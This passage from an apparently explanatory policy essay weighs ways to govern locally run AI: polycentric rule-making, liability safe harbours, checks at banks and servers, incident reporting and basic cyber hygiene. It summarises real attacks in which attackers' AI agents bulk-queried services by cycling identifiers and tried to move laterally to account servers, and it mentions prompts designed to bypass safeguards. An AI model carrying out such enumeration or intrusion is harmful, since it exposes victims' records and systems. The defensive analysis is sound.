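Sokhansanj also wants to divide authority among many bodies, an approach called polycentric governance that Elinor Ostrom and others developed in work on climate change. National regulators, standards bodies, model hubs and professional groups would each make rules in the areas they understand. Healthcare providers might agree on standards for local models that handle patients' notes, and another profession could copy whatever worked. This has an advantage over a single regulator because a clinic's model and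 a hobbyist's image generator pose very different risks.

The main danger, which Sokhansanj acknowledges, is that people will choose the body with the weakest rules. Something similar happened when Civitai's users moved banned models to Hugging Face. The evidence in favour comes mostly from other fields or from institutions with unusual authority over their members. For example, before Canada's federal agencies use certain AI systems, they must assess the systems' impact with a tool developed through public consultation. A government can impose this requirement on its own agencies much more easily than volunteers can impose it on strangers.

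### Liability safe harbours

The threat of a lawsuit can make people more careful but also more secretive. A liability safe harbour protects those who take specified precautions from claims over harm they could not reasonably have anticipated or prevented. Under Sokhansanj's proposal, a model developer might have to document what the model can do and defend against prompts designed to bypass its safeguards, while a user might have to follow the developer's safety instructions. This protection would give both less reason to hide their work.

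This could be especially valuable for small developers, who can't afford to defend a lawsuit over every misuse of a free tool. It could also give auditors better evidence, because developers would have to show that they had taken the precautions. Ohio has tried a similar bargain in cybersecurity, where a company can avoid liability in class actions over data breaches if it had reasonable security controls and responded properly. Utah adopted a version too, while other states have hesitated over anything resembling blanket immunity.

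A safe harbour, however, offers nothing to anonymous evaders who never expect to be caught. It may also leave victims without compensation when a developer took the agreed precautions but they proved inadequate. A 2025 California bill would have let private bodies, designated by the state's attorney general, set the standards for developers who volunteered. Sokhansanj asks whether large technology companies would dominate those bodies, and who would be liable if one of them overlooked a risk. The Ohio law is a precedent for offering legal protection in exchange for precautions, but it doesn't show that this would make local AI safer.

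### Checks where the action lands

A local model can draft a payment or a fraudulent request in private, but neither takes effect unless a bank makes the payment or a website answers the request. The bank or website can refuse without knowing which model wrote the request or where it ran.

The attacks in South Korea show how much this could achieve. According to Vehent, the attackers found services, including one for checking the progress of a loan, that returned sensitive information to anyone who supplied a valid identifier. Their agents then sent requests in bulk, changing the identifier each time. Those requests would have failed if the server had first checked that the requester was entitled to each record. Vehent recommends checking identity, role and ownership for every sensitive query.

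The same approach works for accidents. A bank can hold a first payment to a new supplier until the customer confirms it on another device. A mail service can stop an account that suddenly sends thousands of identical messages, whether the cause is a criminal or an invoice agent stuck in a loop. Service operators have their own reasons to add these checks, and each has to change only one system rather than persuade a million device owners.

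Ansari finds a precedent in anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Governments have built this system over thirty years in more than 200 jurisdictions. It shows that institutions can check enormous numbers of small transactions, but it is little evidence of how much crime they prevent. The system also needs constant adjustments to its reporting thresholds, and international cooperation to trace money that crosses borders or is converted into cryptocurrency.

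Many harms never pass through such a service. A person can generate abusive images at home, and a website can act only if they upload them. Attackers with valid credentials are also hard to recognise. In the Korean attacks, no single request looked abnormal, and the traffic came from dozens of addresses in several countries. The pattern emerged only from a combination of signs, such as one session opening an unusual number of records while the identifiers changed systematically.

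Looking for such patterns means watching customers more closely, and it will sometimes block honest people whose agents work quickly. Checking whether someone is entitled to a record requires no profile of their behaviour, so it makes sense to do that first and reserve closer monitoring for actions that could cause serious damage.

### Learning from incidents

When a check fails, a report from the victim may still protect others. Suppose three offices report that their invoice agents emailed bank details to strangers, and each gives the agent's version, the model file's hash and the tool involved. If all three had installed the same agent update the day before, the agent's maker would know where to look without inspecting the thousands of other offices that use it.

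Ansari draws on medicine safety monitoring and aviation investigation. Regulators collect reports of side effects after a medicine is approved, and must pick out the few severe problems from many minor ones. Because they collect the reports themselves, they depend less on the manufacturer's account. In aviation, investigators are independent of both the airlines and the regulators. Ansari cites a proposal to bring that independence to AI, along with aviation's practice of separating reports from liability so that people have less reason to hide mistakes.

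Reports still depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with AI. An airline knows which aircraft it flew, but a home user may not know which version of a model was running and may have kept no log. Offenders won't report themselves, although their victims might. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the number of reports without knowing how many people use the system. Incident reporting has a good record of finding product faults, but there is little reason to expect it to find people determined to evade the rules.

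Pooled evidence can help even in criminal cases. The FBI's alert on ARTEX combines findings from several investigations into a list of the attackers' methods that any organisation can compare with its own records. But the alert appeared on November 13, and attackers had been using the tool since at least August, so this kind of reporting helps later victims more than the first ones.

### Stronger defences

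Organisations can also make themselves harder to attack, whichever model the attacker uses. Martin reports that the NCSC says standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen in the recent wave. The frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous traffic, so defenders have a fair chance of noticing them. After two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the NCSC advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

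The FBI reports that ARTEX's agents tried several ways of moving from one compromised machine to the servers that control a company's accounts, but security software on the machines blocked them. The agents also listed Windows computers that lacked one such product. Good protection on most of a company's computers may therefore lead an attacker to target the rest.

The NCSC has judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build AI tools for both defence and attack. But it expects attackers to gain more at first, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

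Much of this advice is old, and many organisations still haven't followed it. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the head of the NCSC says far too many significant incidents remain possible "because the fundamentals are not in place". A small office may have nobody who can install an urgent update within hours, and a hospital may be unable to restart its equipment that quickly. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be quieter. Better security mainly prevents intrusions, so it does little to help someone when a stranger uses a home PC to turn their photograph into a sexual image.
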